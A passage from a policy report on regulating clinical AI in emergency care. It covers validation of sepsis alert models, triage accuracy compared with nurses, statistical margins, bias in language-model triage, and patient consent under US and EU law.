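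| Question | FDA clearance | EU device law and the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | Usually judged against an earlier device | The maker must assess and reduce the risks |
| Is it biased? | The FDA may ask for results by patient group | The maker must examine its data for bias |
| Is it accurate on stored data? | Usually part of the evidence | The maker must test and document accuracy |
| Does it work at the hospital that buys it? | Not required for each hospital | Not required for each hospital |
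| Do patients do better? | Seldom requires a trial | Device law requires a clinical evaluation, which may use existing studies |
| Does it still work after an update? | New review for significant changes, unless approved in advance | New assessment after a substantial modification |

Neither route requires a test at every hospital that buys the product. A regulator could hardly run these tests before sale, because it would have to know every buyer in advance. Each hospital therefore has to check whether the maker's results apply to its own patients. A pediatric sepsis model shows why they may not.

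### A pediatric sepsis model in two emergency departments

*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports an external validation, a test on patients from a place or period that the developers had not used to build the model. The study examined visits to two emergency departments in a large pediatric health system between January 2021 and April 2024. When the model's score for a child passed a threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse's work and prompted staff to hold a sepsis huddle, a short team discussion about the child.

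The researchers compared the model's accuracy with the vendor's own figures, taking into account the threshold the hospitals used and when each alert appeared. Performance was substantially below what the vendor had reported. The study's abstract does not quantify the difference. It does give results for treatment and outcomes before and after the hospitals introduced the model:

| Measure | Before | After |
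|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | 268,102 | 331,061 |
| Sepsis cases | 741 (0.28%) | 1,114 (0.34%) |
| Average time to first antibiotic | 112 minutes | 102 minutes |
| Deaths within 30 days | 45 (6.1%) | 52 (4.7%) |
| Admissions to intensive care | 646 (87%) | 941 (84%) |
| Days free of intensive care | 6 | 5 |

Children also received their first fluid bolus, a rapid dose of intravenous fluid, 16.7 minutes sooner after the change. This was the clearest improvement, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 31.8 minutes. The result for antibiotics was borderline, with an interval from 19.1 minutes faster to 0.1 minutes slower. Differences in deaths, intensive care admissions and days free of intensive care could all be due to chance, and the last was in the wrong direction.

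The model may still have helped despite being less accurate than advertised, perhaps because the huddles made staff act sooner. But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the model's effect from other changes in the departments. The study period included part of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the share of visits with sepsis rose. If staff had started to recognize milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even without better treatment. A randomized trial, in which nurses received alerts for only some children, would provide stronger evidence.

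At a prevalence of 0.34%, even a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be right in only about 3% of its alerts. Models that look excellent on stored data have the same problem. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* used records from five health systems and reported AUROC values of 0.92 to 0.94. The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At 90% sensitivity, these models would still produce about 59 alerts for each child who develops sepsis, according to PECARN, a US research network for pediatric emergency care.

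### Why local results differ from the vendor's

The pediatric study attributes such gaps to differences in workflow, record-keeping and patients. A model may rely on a measurement that one hospital records on arrival and another records an hour later. Even if both hospitals treated similar children in similar ways, the second would get its alerts later.

A model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested one model on 198,494 patient encounters and found that its performance varied substantially among three common definitions. A hospital can therefore fail to reproduce a figure that a vendor reported honestly, because the two count cases differently.

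A study can also overstate a model's accuracy by ignoring when its alerts arrive. Some studies take the model's highest score during a patient's stay and check whether the patient had sepsis at any point. If the score rises only after a physician has ordered antibiotics, this method still counts the prediction as correct, although the alert came too late to be useful. A hospital should count only the alerts that arrive before staff have recognized the illness.

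The same product can perform differently even among large hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* studied 227,091 inpatient encounters at four US health systems and found AUROC values from 0.82 to 0.92 for the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model. The paper recommended that each institution validate the model locally and noted that health systems commonly adopt such tools without doing so. Results can be much worse in an emergency department. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim et al., 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% in two county emergency departments.

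### How a hospital can test and monitor a model

A hospital can first run the software silently, hiding its scores from clinicians. Staff then compare the scores with what happened to the patients. This takes time but exposes nobody to wrong advice, and it shows the hospital how many alerts a given threshold would cause before nurses have to answer them.

*Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model*, a 2025 preprint, used this method on 1,058 encounters with children bound for intensive care. The locally built model had an AUROC of 81.8%, against 57.5% for a vendor's model. The comparison favors the local model because its developers built it for these particular patients, who had all received fluids but no antibiotics. The vendor's model might do better among all arriving children. Still, a hospital that wanted help with this group would have learned that the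 vendor's model was barely better than chance.

Small hospitals may not have enough cases for a reliable test. Suppose a department sees 20,000 children a year and 0.34% of them, or 68, have sepsis. If the model flags 80% of those cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. Checking for bias is even harder, because a group that makes up a tenth of the patients would contribute about seven cases, too few to distinguish a serious fault from chance.

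Testing also has to continue after launch, because performance can change even when the software does not. In April 2020, less than a month after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests dataset shift as a possible cause, meaning that the patients now differed from those used to develop the model. A rule that requires new tests only after an update would miss this kind of change. Tracking weekly alert counts would reveal it quickly, though staff would then need to find out whether the extra alerts were wrong or the patients were sicker.

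### Would a state certificate add anything?

A state certificate is easiest to justify for software that the FDA does not review. A program that suggests diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory results can be exempt from review if the decision is not urgent and the physician can examine the basis for its suggestions. A hospital can then buy the program without a federal reviewer having checked its accuracy. A state could require evidence of accuracy for such products and ask for yearly results, as HB5115 did for bias, instead of relying on one test before sale.

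A state review of FDA-cleared software could easily duplicate federal work. A maker might have to submit the same accuracy study to both the FDA and the state, and if other states adopted their own rules, it would have to meet many versions of the requirement. The cost would be hardest to bear for small companies and for hospitals that build their own tools. Duplication is a weaker objection if the state asks for something new, such as results from Illinois hospitals.

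Federal law may also prevent a state from adding requirements, because the federal device statute bars states from imposing safety or effectiveness requirements on a device that differ from or add to the federal ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed an injured patient's state-law claims over a device that had gone through 510(k), partly because that process focuses on equivalence rather than safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked such claims over a device that had gone through the FDA's much stricter premarket approval. Both cases concerned lawsuits after an injury, so they do not settle whether Illinois could keep a cleared product out of its hospitals. The state could argue that its certificate concerns discrimination rather than safety, but a triage tool that misses serious illness in one group of patients is also unsafe.

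Both objections largely disappear for software that is exempt from FDA review, because it is not a device. Illinois could have limited its certificate to those products, but that would have left out sepsis alarms and the software that reads ECGs and CT scans, which are among the tools whose errors matter most in an emergency.

HB5115 gave the work to the state's public health and technology departments, which would also have needed people who understand clinical testing, statistics and software. The departments could have hired outside investigators, but would still have had to judge the results. The slow work on European standards suggests that even a much larger government would find it hard to define an adequate test.

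A state may be better placed to collect results than to certify products. It could require hospitals to run new software silently, use the same definitions, and report their results. Ten departments with 68 sepsis cases each would have 680 in total, enough to estimate the model's sensitivity to within about three percentage points. The group with seven cases at one hospital would have about 68 across all ten, enough to detect a large bias but not a small one.

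## Is the algorithm at least as accurate as existing means?

HB5115 would have required an algorithm to be at least as accurate as "other diagnostic means". For software that assigns triage levels, the obvious comparison is with the nurses who assign them now. Nurses miss many critically ill patients, so a tool could match their accuracy and still be a poor safeguard.

### How often triage nurses get it wrong

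The largest study of triage errors covers 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California between 2016 and 2020. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) estimated that nurses overtriaged 28.9% of these patients and undertriaged 3.3%.

The undertriage figure looks small mainly because few people who come to an emergency department are critically ill. Nurses assigned level 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of the patients who needed a critical intervention, such as a ventilator or an emergency transfusion. The others included stroke patients at level 4 who needed clot-dissolving drugs, and patients with septic shock at level 3 who needed a ventilator. Specificity was 83.4%, so nurses kept most of the less ill patients out of the top two levels.

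Undertriage rates varied threefold between the hospitals. A model that beats the average nurse across such a group could still do worse than the nurses at the best hospital. A hospital that compares software with a published average may therefore be using the wrong benchmark.

Nurses seem to find children harder to triage. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024) used similar automated measures on children's visits. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that in the study's more than a million visits, nurses chose the right level 34.1% of the time, overtriaged 58.5% of patients and undertriaged 7.4%. Children with behavioral health problems are particularly hard to triage. ALiEM, an education site for emergency physicians, summarizes a 2026 study in which nurses overtriaged 57% of these visits and put 83.5% at level 2. With so many patients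 at the same level, the level gives staff little help in deciding whom to see first.

The two studies of version 4 may not describe current practice. The Emergency Nurses Association released version 5 in 2023, with clearer guidance on levels 1 and 2 and on bias. Sax and colleagues warn against applying their results to the new version. A hospital that wants to compare software with its own nurses would have to measure how accurately they triage now.

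### What counts as the right level

Researchers can judge a triage level by expert opinion, by what later happened to the patient, or by the care the patient received. These standards can give different results for the same patient.

Suppose a man with diabetes arrives feeling shaky, and the nurse assigns level 3. A physician finds that his blood sugar is low and injects concentrated glucose. He recovers and goes home three hours later. Sax and colleagues would classify this as undertriage because their rules count the injection as a critical intervention. A study that looked only at hospital admission would not. An expert who read the notes might agree with either. The choice of definition affects more than a few cases, since concentrated glucose featured in 11,984 of the 176,131 visits that Sax and colleagues classified as undertriage.

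Sax and colleagues combined critical interventions with the number of resources each patient used. Five emergency physicians and three nurses agreed on the list of interventions and turned it into rules that software could apply to millions of records. When pairs of these clinicians reviewed 200 records without seeing the software's answers, they agreed with the software 96% of the time. This shows that the software followed the team's judgment, though another team might have written different rules.

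Counting resources is also an imperfect way to judge triage, because physicians differ in what they order. Under the study's rules, a level 3 patient who used fewer than two kinds of resource was overtriaged. If a nurse assigns level 3 to a patient with stomach pain, that counts as an error if the physician orders only blood tests, but not if the physician adds a CT scan. Sax and colleagues cite research in which physicians' use of resources varied as much as twofold. The rules also rely on hindsight, so a patient who deteriorates unexpectedly two hours after triage may count as undertriaged even if there were no signs for the nurse to notice.

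Later outcomes are easier to count, but judging triage by them can mark a nurse wrong for following the scale. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* judged the ESI by whether 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness went to a critical care unit. By that standard, the ESI undertriaged 1.3% and overtriaged 65.5%. Many patients with chest pain belong in level 2 because they might be having a heart attack, which can be confirmed or ruled out only after tests. Prompt treatment can also change the outcome, so a patient who recovers quickly because of it may look overtriaged.

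Even death is an imperfect measure of triage accuracy. Mirhaghi (2025), in *Comment on van wegen et al*, discusses a study that reported in-hospital mortality in the least urgent category of 12.4% under the Dutch triage standard, 6.3% under the Manchester system and 0.8% under the ESI. The researchers took this as a sign that the ESI may carry less risk of undertriage. But someone near the end of life might come in with a minor problem and die in hospital days later, without having needed faster care on arrival.

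Experts can take account of pain, distress and confusion, which are hard to extract from a record. Sax and colleagues cite a review in which more than three-quarters of triage studies relied on experts who read records or simulated cases. These studies were usually small, and experts can disagree. Earlier research put the ESI's error rate between 12% and 45%, depending on the definition of error.

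The standard used to judge accuracy can favor the software. A model trained to predict intensive care admission will probably look good in a study that uses intensive care admission as the right answer. Nurses using the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) instead sort patients into levels 3 to 5 by expected resources, which gives limited weight to the risk of harm, according to ACEP Now, a magazine for emergency physicians. Between 50% and 70% of patients end up at level 3. A model that separates the sicker level 3 patients from the rest is useful, but the nurses did not fail at sorting patients by expected resources.

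### Why total accuracy misleads

Total accuracy, the share of patients a tool classifies correctly, can be higher for the more dangerous tool. Suppose 10,000 patients arrive and 300 are critically ill. Tool A has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, while Tool B has 60% sensitivity and 81% specificity. The table also includes nurses, with the sensitivity and specificity that Sax and colleagues found, and a program that never flags anyone.

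| | Tool A | Tool B | Nurses | Program that flags nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critically ill patients found | 270 | 180 | 198 | 0 |
| Critically ill patients missed | 30 | 120 | 102 | 300 |
| False alarms | 1,940 | 1,843 | 1,610 | 0 |
| Correct answers in total | 8,030 | 8,037 | 8,288 | 9,700 |

Tool B classifies seven more patients correctly than Tool A, but it misses four times as many who are critically ill. B's specificity is one percentage point higher, which gives it 97 more correct answers among the 9,700 patients who are not critically ill. A's sensitivity is 30 points higher, but this gives it only 90 more correct answers because only 300 patients are critically ill.

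The nurses had higher total accuracy than both tools. A hospital that used total accuracy to apply HB5115's condition would have to reject Tool A, even though Tool A misses 30 critically ill patients and the nurses miss 102. The program that flags nobody would meet the condition, because its total accuracy is 97%.

Tool A finds 72 more critically ill patients than the nurses do, but it also raises 330 more false alarms, between four and five for each extra patient found. Whether that makes it better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A department with spare beds would probably accept the extra alarms, but in a crowded one, each false alarm could delay care for someone who is sicker.

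The same conflict appears in a study at a children's emergency department in Istanbul. Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic (2026), in *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence*, compared the ESI levels assigned by nurses and two language models with those assigned by pediatric specialists, treating the specialists' levels as correct. The specialists rated 129 of the 1,505 children as critical.

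| | Correct level | Critical children found | Overtriaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 53.1% | 48 of 129 | 12.4% |
| Grok 3 | 47.0% | 126 of 129 | 36.3% |
| ChatGPT 4o | 76.1% | 107 of 129 | 9.1% |

The nurses had higher total accuracy than Grok 3, a model from xAI, but they missed 81 critical children, while Grok 3 missed three. ChatGPT 4o did better than the nurses on every measure in the table, but it missed 22 critical children, more than Grok 3 did. A hospital could prefer either model, depending on how much overtriage it could tolerate.

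The study has several weaknesses as a test of live triage. It left out children who came by ambulance or had injuries, and none of the 1,505 children it included was at level 1. Nobody measured how often two specialists would have agreed on a child's triage level. The researchers entered each child's complaint, medical history and vital signs into the models after the examination, so a person had already collected and organized the information. The study took place in spring 2025, and newer models may perform differently.

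Written test cases can also distort accuracy, because their writers choose how many are urgent. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* tested six models on 50 cases and reported 89.11% accuracy. Half the cases needed immediate emergency evaluation, so a program that always recommended it would have scored 50%. In the invented department above, a program that called everyone critically ill would score 3%. A hospital therefore needs to know the mix of patients used to calculate an accuracy figure.

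### How much worse is acceptable

"At least as accurate" also needs a statistical definition, because no study can prove that two methods are exactly equal. Researchers can set a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest shortfall in accuracy they will accept. They then estimate the difference in accuracy between the algorithm and the existing method, with a confidence interval that gives the range of differences consistent with the data. The algorithm passes if even the worst end of that range is within the margin.

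For example, suppose nurses identify 66% of critically ill patients, a tool identifies 65%, and the margin is three percentage points. If the confidence interval runs from four points worse to two points better, the tool fails, because the true shortfall could exceed three points. The tool would pass if a larger study found the same 65% with an interval from 2.5 points worse to half a point better.

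A study comparing the tool with triage nurses has to be large. If nurses triaged one group and the tool another, researchers would need about 1,900 critically ill patients in each group to get a confidence interval of three percentage points either side of the estimate. If 3% of arrivals are critically ill, that means roughly 64,000 patients in each group. The study would need fewer patients if the nurses and the tool assessed the same ones, but a single hospital could still struggle to reach that number.

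HB5115 does not specify a margin. A strict reading implies a margin of zero, so the whole interval would have to favor the tool. A hospital would have to prove that the tool was better, although the bill requires only that it be as good. A loose reading would let a hospital compare two observed percentages and ignore the uncertainty, so a tool exactly as good as the nurses would pass about half the time by luck.

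Sensitivity and specificity need separate margins, because a single margin for total accuracy would bring back the problem of Tools A and B. Among the 10,000 invented patients, a three-point loss of sensitivity means nine more missed critical illnesses, while the same loss of specificity means 291 more false alarms. There is no reason to suppose that these two losses are equally serious.

No one seems to have settled what the margins for triage should be. Sax and colleagues write that reducing undertriage may increase overtriage, and that more research on the harm from each could help health systems decide what levels are acceptable. That decision also involves a value judgment about how many people should wait longer so that one dangerous illness is found sooner.

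The maker of a tool should not make that judgment alone, because a wider margin makes its product easier to approve. Under HB5115, the hospital would probably have made the judgment by default. Hospitals know how crowded they are, but they too have an interest in approving software they want to buy. A public body that included emergency clinicians and former patients would be a better choice. It should publish the margins before anyone sees a tool's results, and hospitals could then adopt stricter ones. The body might reasonably allow a slightly larger shortfall for a tool that is much faster than the alternative, since a late diagnosis can also harm the patient.

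### Good rankings and uncertain thresholds

Much of the published evidence measures how well models rank patients, not how many they would miss in use. Ashour and El-Banna reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage. Four of these tested how well AI models predicted critical care or deterioration in adult emergency departments, with a pooled AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.874. A model with this score would rank a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not about 87% of the time.

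Direct comparisons in four studies also favored the AI models, by 0.065 to 0.120. The differences are substantial, but the reviewers could not combine them because the studies reported too little about the uncertainty of each difference.

Results varied a lot between the studies behind this average. The average's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.845 to 0.898, but the prediction interval, which estimates where a new study's result would probably fall, is wider, from 0.803 to 0.922. The reviewers attribute 94.4% of the variation between the studies to real differences rather than chance. A hospital that buys a triage model could therefore get noticeably better or worse results than the average.

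Even a reliable AUC would not show whether a model is safer than the nurse, because a hospital has to choose a threshold. As a rough illustration, assume that risk scores follow bell curves of equal width for patients who are critically ill and those who are not. A model with an AUC of 0.874 could then behave in either of these ways among the 10,000 patients:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
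|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 80% | 95% |
| Sensitivity | about 78% | about 49% |
| Critically ill patients missed | about 65 | about 153 |
| False alarms | 1,940 | 485 |

The model finds more critically ill patients than the nurses in the earlier table at the lower threshold but fewer at the higher one, although its AUC is the same at both. Total accuracy is better at the higher threshold, about 94% compared with 80%, because the model raises fewer false alarms. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the AUC and the 94% accuracy of a tool that misses half the critically ill patients.

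Ashour and El-Banna likewise conclude that a good AUC does not show that a model performs better at the thresholds clinicians would use, improves patient outcomes, or is ready for routine care. Many of the studies reported too little about results at particular thresholds and about calibration, which is whether patients given a 10% risk deteriorate about 10% of the time. A poorly calibrated model can rank patients well and still put many of them on the wrong side of a threshold. Few studies included external validation.

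In a Yale-led study of 174,648 visits to working emergency departments, described by CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, nurses identified 78.8% of patients who needed critical care before they began using an AI tool and 83.1% afterward. The increase is encouraging, but it reflects nurses and software together, so it cannot show how accurate the software is alone.

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* reports a randomized study of 18,000 adults, divided equally between an AI-supported system, the ESI and the Manchester system. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with the AI-supported system than with Manchester (confidence interval 53% to 68%), a surprisingly large effect for a triage tool. If the result is a simple comparison of two groups of 6,000, an interval that narrow implies that about 6%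 of the Manchester group died there, which seems implausibly high for general emergency care. The study took place at one center over a short period, and its authors say they could not firmly establish cause. Other hospitals would need to repeat it before anyone relied on the size of the benefit.

### A language model against two physicians

Large language models can suggest both diagnoses and triage levels, so they fit HB5115's wording about "diagnostic results" more closely. In April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues published a study in *Science* comparing physicians with o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. One part of the study used the records of 76 emergency department patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

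According to the 2024 preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, the researchers selected the patients at random. They asked for diagnoses at triage, at the first evaluation by a physician, and at admission to a ward or intensive care. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the model and two doctors worked from the same patients' records. Other physicians then graded the answers without knowing who had produced them.

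The model's lead over the physicians was largest at triage, when the least information was available. Its diagnosis at that stage was correct or nearly correct in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for the physicians, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. SAN's *AI outperforms doctors in diagnosis tests* reports that by admission the figures were 81% for the model and 70% and 79% for the physicians.

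These percentages are based on small numbers of patients. At triage, the model was right in 51 cases and the better physician in 42. By admission, they differed by only one or two cases. With 76 patients, the model's true accuracy at triage could plausibly be from about 56% to 77%. Two physicians are also too few to represent the profession, and a different pair might have done noticeably better or worse.

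The design's strengths are that it used ordinary hospital records, which are less tidy than cases written for an exam, and hid the source of each answer so that the graders could not favor either side. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs whose symptoms worsened after initially improving. The medical team suspected that the medication was not working. The model suggested that the patient's history of lupus, which can inflame the heart, could explain the symptoms, and it was correct.

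However, the physicians in the comparison worked without seeing the patient. The model received only text, and KIOS notes that clinicians also use images, sounds and nonverbal cues. Hospital staff had already asked the questions and decided what to record. The result therefore applies to second opinions based on a chart, and the model might do worse if it had to gather the information itself.

The scoring also does not account for how dangerous each mistake is, so a model that missed a clot in the lungs could get the same score as one that missed a mild infection. David Reich of Mount Sinai, who was not involved in the study, told KIOS that the model was accurate and possibly ready for use, but that no one yet knew how to introduce it in a way that improves care. Brodeur and colleagues also call for trials with patients. The word "superhuman" was in the preprint's title but is not in the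 published paper's.

Diagnosing a patient correctly is also different from judging how urgently they need care. Another 2026 study tested ChatGPT Health, a tool for the public, on 60 invented patients and compared its advice with physician consensus. *Mount Sinai raises concerns over ChatGPT triage safety*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the tool undertriaged more than half the cases that needed emergency care. It handled obvious emergencies such as stroke well, but in more complicated cases it often reassured users even after identifying dangerous symptoms. Hospitals do not use this tool for triage, so the result is little evidence about their software, but it suggests that hospitals should test diagnosis and triage separately, even when one model does both.

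Earlier studies of language models are mainly of historical interest. *Doctors and nurses are better than AI at triaging patients* (2025), a press release from the European Society for Emergency Medicine (EUSEM), reports that GPT-3.5 triaged 50.4% of written cases correctly, compared with 65.5% for nurses and 70.6% for doctors. GPT-3.5 was already old when the researchers presented the results.

GPT-4 did better in a 2024 study from the University of California, San Francisco. *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills* (Berthold, 2024) describes how researchers used records from 251,000 adult visits, gave the model pairs of patients with different ESI levels, and asked which patient was more urgent. *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage* (Solomon, 2024) reports that GPT-4 agreed with the ESI in 8,940 of 10,000 pairs. Because the nurses' own ESI levels served as the right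 answers, the test could measure agreement with nurses but could not show that GPT-4 was better than they were.

### When the average hides harm to a group

An algorithm can be accurate overall but inaccurate for some patients. Suppose that 30 of the 300 critically ill patients in the earlier example have a psychiatric history, and Tool A finds only 18 of them. If it finds 252 of the other 270, it still finds 90% overall. If nurses found two-thirds of critically ill patients in both groups, they would find 20 of the 30 with a psychiatric history. Tool A would then be much better than the nurses overall but slightly worse for patients with a psychiatric history.

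UT Southwestern Medical Center's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) summarizes a study from the center, which Jarrett and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine*. The researchers used emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess to pair patients who had seemed similarly ill on arrival. They asked three open-source language models which patient was more likely to deteriorate and should have priority. With neutral clinical information, all three chose the higher-risk patient at rates well above chance.

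The researchers then added details to the records, such as frequent emergency visits, a psychiatric history or drug use, and checked whether this changed the models' choices. The study made 221,556 comparisons across 18 kinds of detail, according to *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026), an article on a small science news site.

Describing patients as frequent visitors caused harm in every model and set of records. It moved a model's choice away from the patient who later deteriorated in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Alexander also reports that adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm. A hospital that checked only for racial bias could therefore have missed the largest problems the study found.

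The study used later deterioration as its standard, and counted a changed answer as harmful when it put the wrong patient first. This makes it more persuasive than a test of only whether a model treats two descriptions alike. The researchers also added the details themselves, so they could separate the effect of a label from other differences between patients.

The evidence on wording is weaker. Stigmatizing phrases caused 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harm than neutral ones, but some of the paired phrases differ in content as well as tone. One pair compared "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with a description of a patient who had injected heroin that day. A clinician would treat these as different medical facts, so part of the change may come from the facts rather than the stigma. The pair about frequent visits has a similar problem, because a patient with several chronic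 conditions has not necessarily made 17 visits in a year.

The models chose between two patients and did not rank a full emergency department waiting room, where one wrong choice could matter more or less depending on the queue. The effects also varied widely between models, so neither the 9.4% nor the 9.5% is a good estimate for an untested product.

*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) concludes that stigmatizing language in clinical notes skews the decisions of language models. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested triage models for bias across combinations of sex and race. It found that language models handled missing data and changes in the patient population better than conventional machine learning, but it also found pervasive bias. This differs from the UT Southwestern result on race, perhaps because the studies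 used different models and tests. It would be unwise to conclude from one study that racial bias has been solved.

Nurses are also a biased benchmark. Sax and colleagues found that Black patients were 18.5% more likely than White patients to be undertriaged, after adjusting for differences such as age, illness and vital signs. For Black men compared with White women, the figure was 41.0%. In Aygun and colleagues' Istanbul study, nurses recognized 59.5% of critical children who had a chronic illness but only 28.3% of those without one. A tool might therefore greatly help one group while making care worse for another, and a hospital would need the nurses' and the tool's results for each group to find out.

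A single hospital will seldom have enough critically ill patients in a small group to measure the tool's accuracy for that group directly. It can instead repeat the UT Southwestern method on its own past records by adding a label to many patients' summaries and counting how often the tool's recommendation gets worse. It can use almost any record, so it does not have to wait for enough patients with a psychiatric history to deteriorate. This method would not detect errors that arise in other ways, such as when a nurse does not record a symptom because the patient speaks little English.

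## Can an emergency patient choose care without the algorithm?

Patients can usually refuse a test. They seldom have a clear right to the same test done without software, which is what HB5115's consent clause would have given them. Part of the difficulty is that "an alternative" to an algorithm can mean four things:

- The hospital has another way to make the diagnosis, whether or not this patient gets it.
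- A clinician reaches a conclusion without seeing the software's output.
- The patient may refuse, and staff must then leave the software out of her care.
- The patient may have the software's result reviewed by a clinician after it has run.

A hospital can offer one of these without the others. For instance, a patient who asks for a review may get it from a physician who has already seen the software's answer, so the review is not independent.

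### Consent and its emergency exception

Informed consent means that a patient agrees to treatment after learning what it involves, its risks, the alternatives and the likely result of refusing. Some US states require physicians to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, and others require what a reasonable physician would tell the patient. For routine tests, patients typically sign one general consent form at registration.

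It is unclear whether these consent rules cover software. A hospital can argue that consent to an ECG is enough, because a program that reads the trace does nothing further to the patient's body. A patient could reply that the program affects the diagnosis and that a reasonable person would want to know about it. In Texas, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment. In an emergency, they may do so afterward, as soon as reasonably possible. The Act does not give patients a right to refuse the use of AI.

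The emergency exception lets clinicians treat a patient who cannot consent. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court said the exception applies when the patient is unconscious or otherwise unable to consent, and the harm from not treating is imminent and greater than the harm the treatment might cause. The court added that physicians should try to get a relative's consent if there is time.

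Urgency alone is therefore not enough for the exception to apply. A man who is having a heart attack but understands what the physician tells him can still refuse treatment. The exception also does not apply when staff know that the patient has refused the treatment. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), an Ontario court upheld damages against a physician who gave blood to an unconscious woman despite a card in her purse refusing transfusions.

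### The duty to examine

In the United States, the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) of 1986 requires almost every hospital with an emergency department to provide a medical screening examination to anyone who comes in and asks for care, whether or not they can pay. The examination must determine whether the patient has an emergency medical condition, using the tests routinely available to the department. If so, the hospital must stabilize the patient or arrange a proper transfer.

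Federal rules require a qualified individual to conduct the examination, so a hospital probably could not leave it to software alone. But EMTALA does not require the examiner to work without an algorithm. Triage does not count as the examination because it only determines the order in which patients are seen. EMTALA also sets no maximum wait.

If a patient refuses the software, the hospital still has to provide the screening examination. Federal courts generally judge a screening by comparing it with what the same hospital gives other patients with similar symptoms, as in *Baber v. Hospital Corporation of America* (1992). If every other patient with chest pain gets an AI reading, the hospital may later have to explain why this patient did not. Staff would be wise to record what they offered, what they told the patient about the risk, and what they did instead.

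### Solely automated decisions in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives European patients a right that sounds much closer to a choice. Under Article 22, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The UK has since replaced this article with its own Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

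An organization may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

A solely automated decision may use health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and safeguards are again required. The GDPR also allows health data to be processed to provide care or to protect the life of someone who cannot consent, but under Article 22 neither ground is enough for a solely automated decision. A hospital may therefore process an unconscious patient's scan to save her life, but it cannot let software alone decide her treatment on that basis.

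The word "solely" limits when the article applies, since most emergency software leaves the decision to a clinician. Hannah van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, explains that EU data protection authorities require meaningful involvement by a competent person who can change the decision. A nurse who only clicks to confirm each triage level might not meet this requirement.

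A court ruling on credit scores may widen the article's scope further. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score could itself be a "decision", even though a bank made the final choice, because a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If nurses entered the suggested triage level for 98 of every 100 patients, a patient could argue that the suggestion had in effect decided her level. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* similarly warns that formal human involvement may not be enough if the clinician routinely defers. However, a high rate of agreement could also mean that the software is usually right. No court seems to have applied the ruling to triage. There is experimental evidence on the separate question of whether the nurses' review is independent in practice.

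Even when Article 22 of the GDPR applies, it gives patients only a weak right to care without software. Van Kolfschooten points out that human intervention comes at the end of the process, when a delayed diagnosis may already have done harm. The GDPR does not entitle patients to a human decision instead of an automated one. The right to physical integrity lets patients refuse an automated procedure, but does not guarantee them another treatment. Van Kolfschooten would still keep Article 22 and interpret it in light of medical ethics, partly because it could prevent abuses such as software refusing someone emergency care because of their medical history.

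According to the abstract of a 2026 legal study, reproduced on AI vendor OwnYourAI's page *Regulating AI-Driven Triage*, Article 22 makes fully automated triage difficult to justify. The vendor adds that explicit consent is hard to obtain in triage, that a law authorizing full automation would need to guarantee human review, and that a wrong triage decision may be irreversible. These points favor software that advises a clinician. The study also calls for hospitals to assess the effects on data protection and fundamental rights, which would help them design better systems before patients arrive.

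### The right to an explanation

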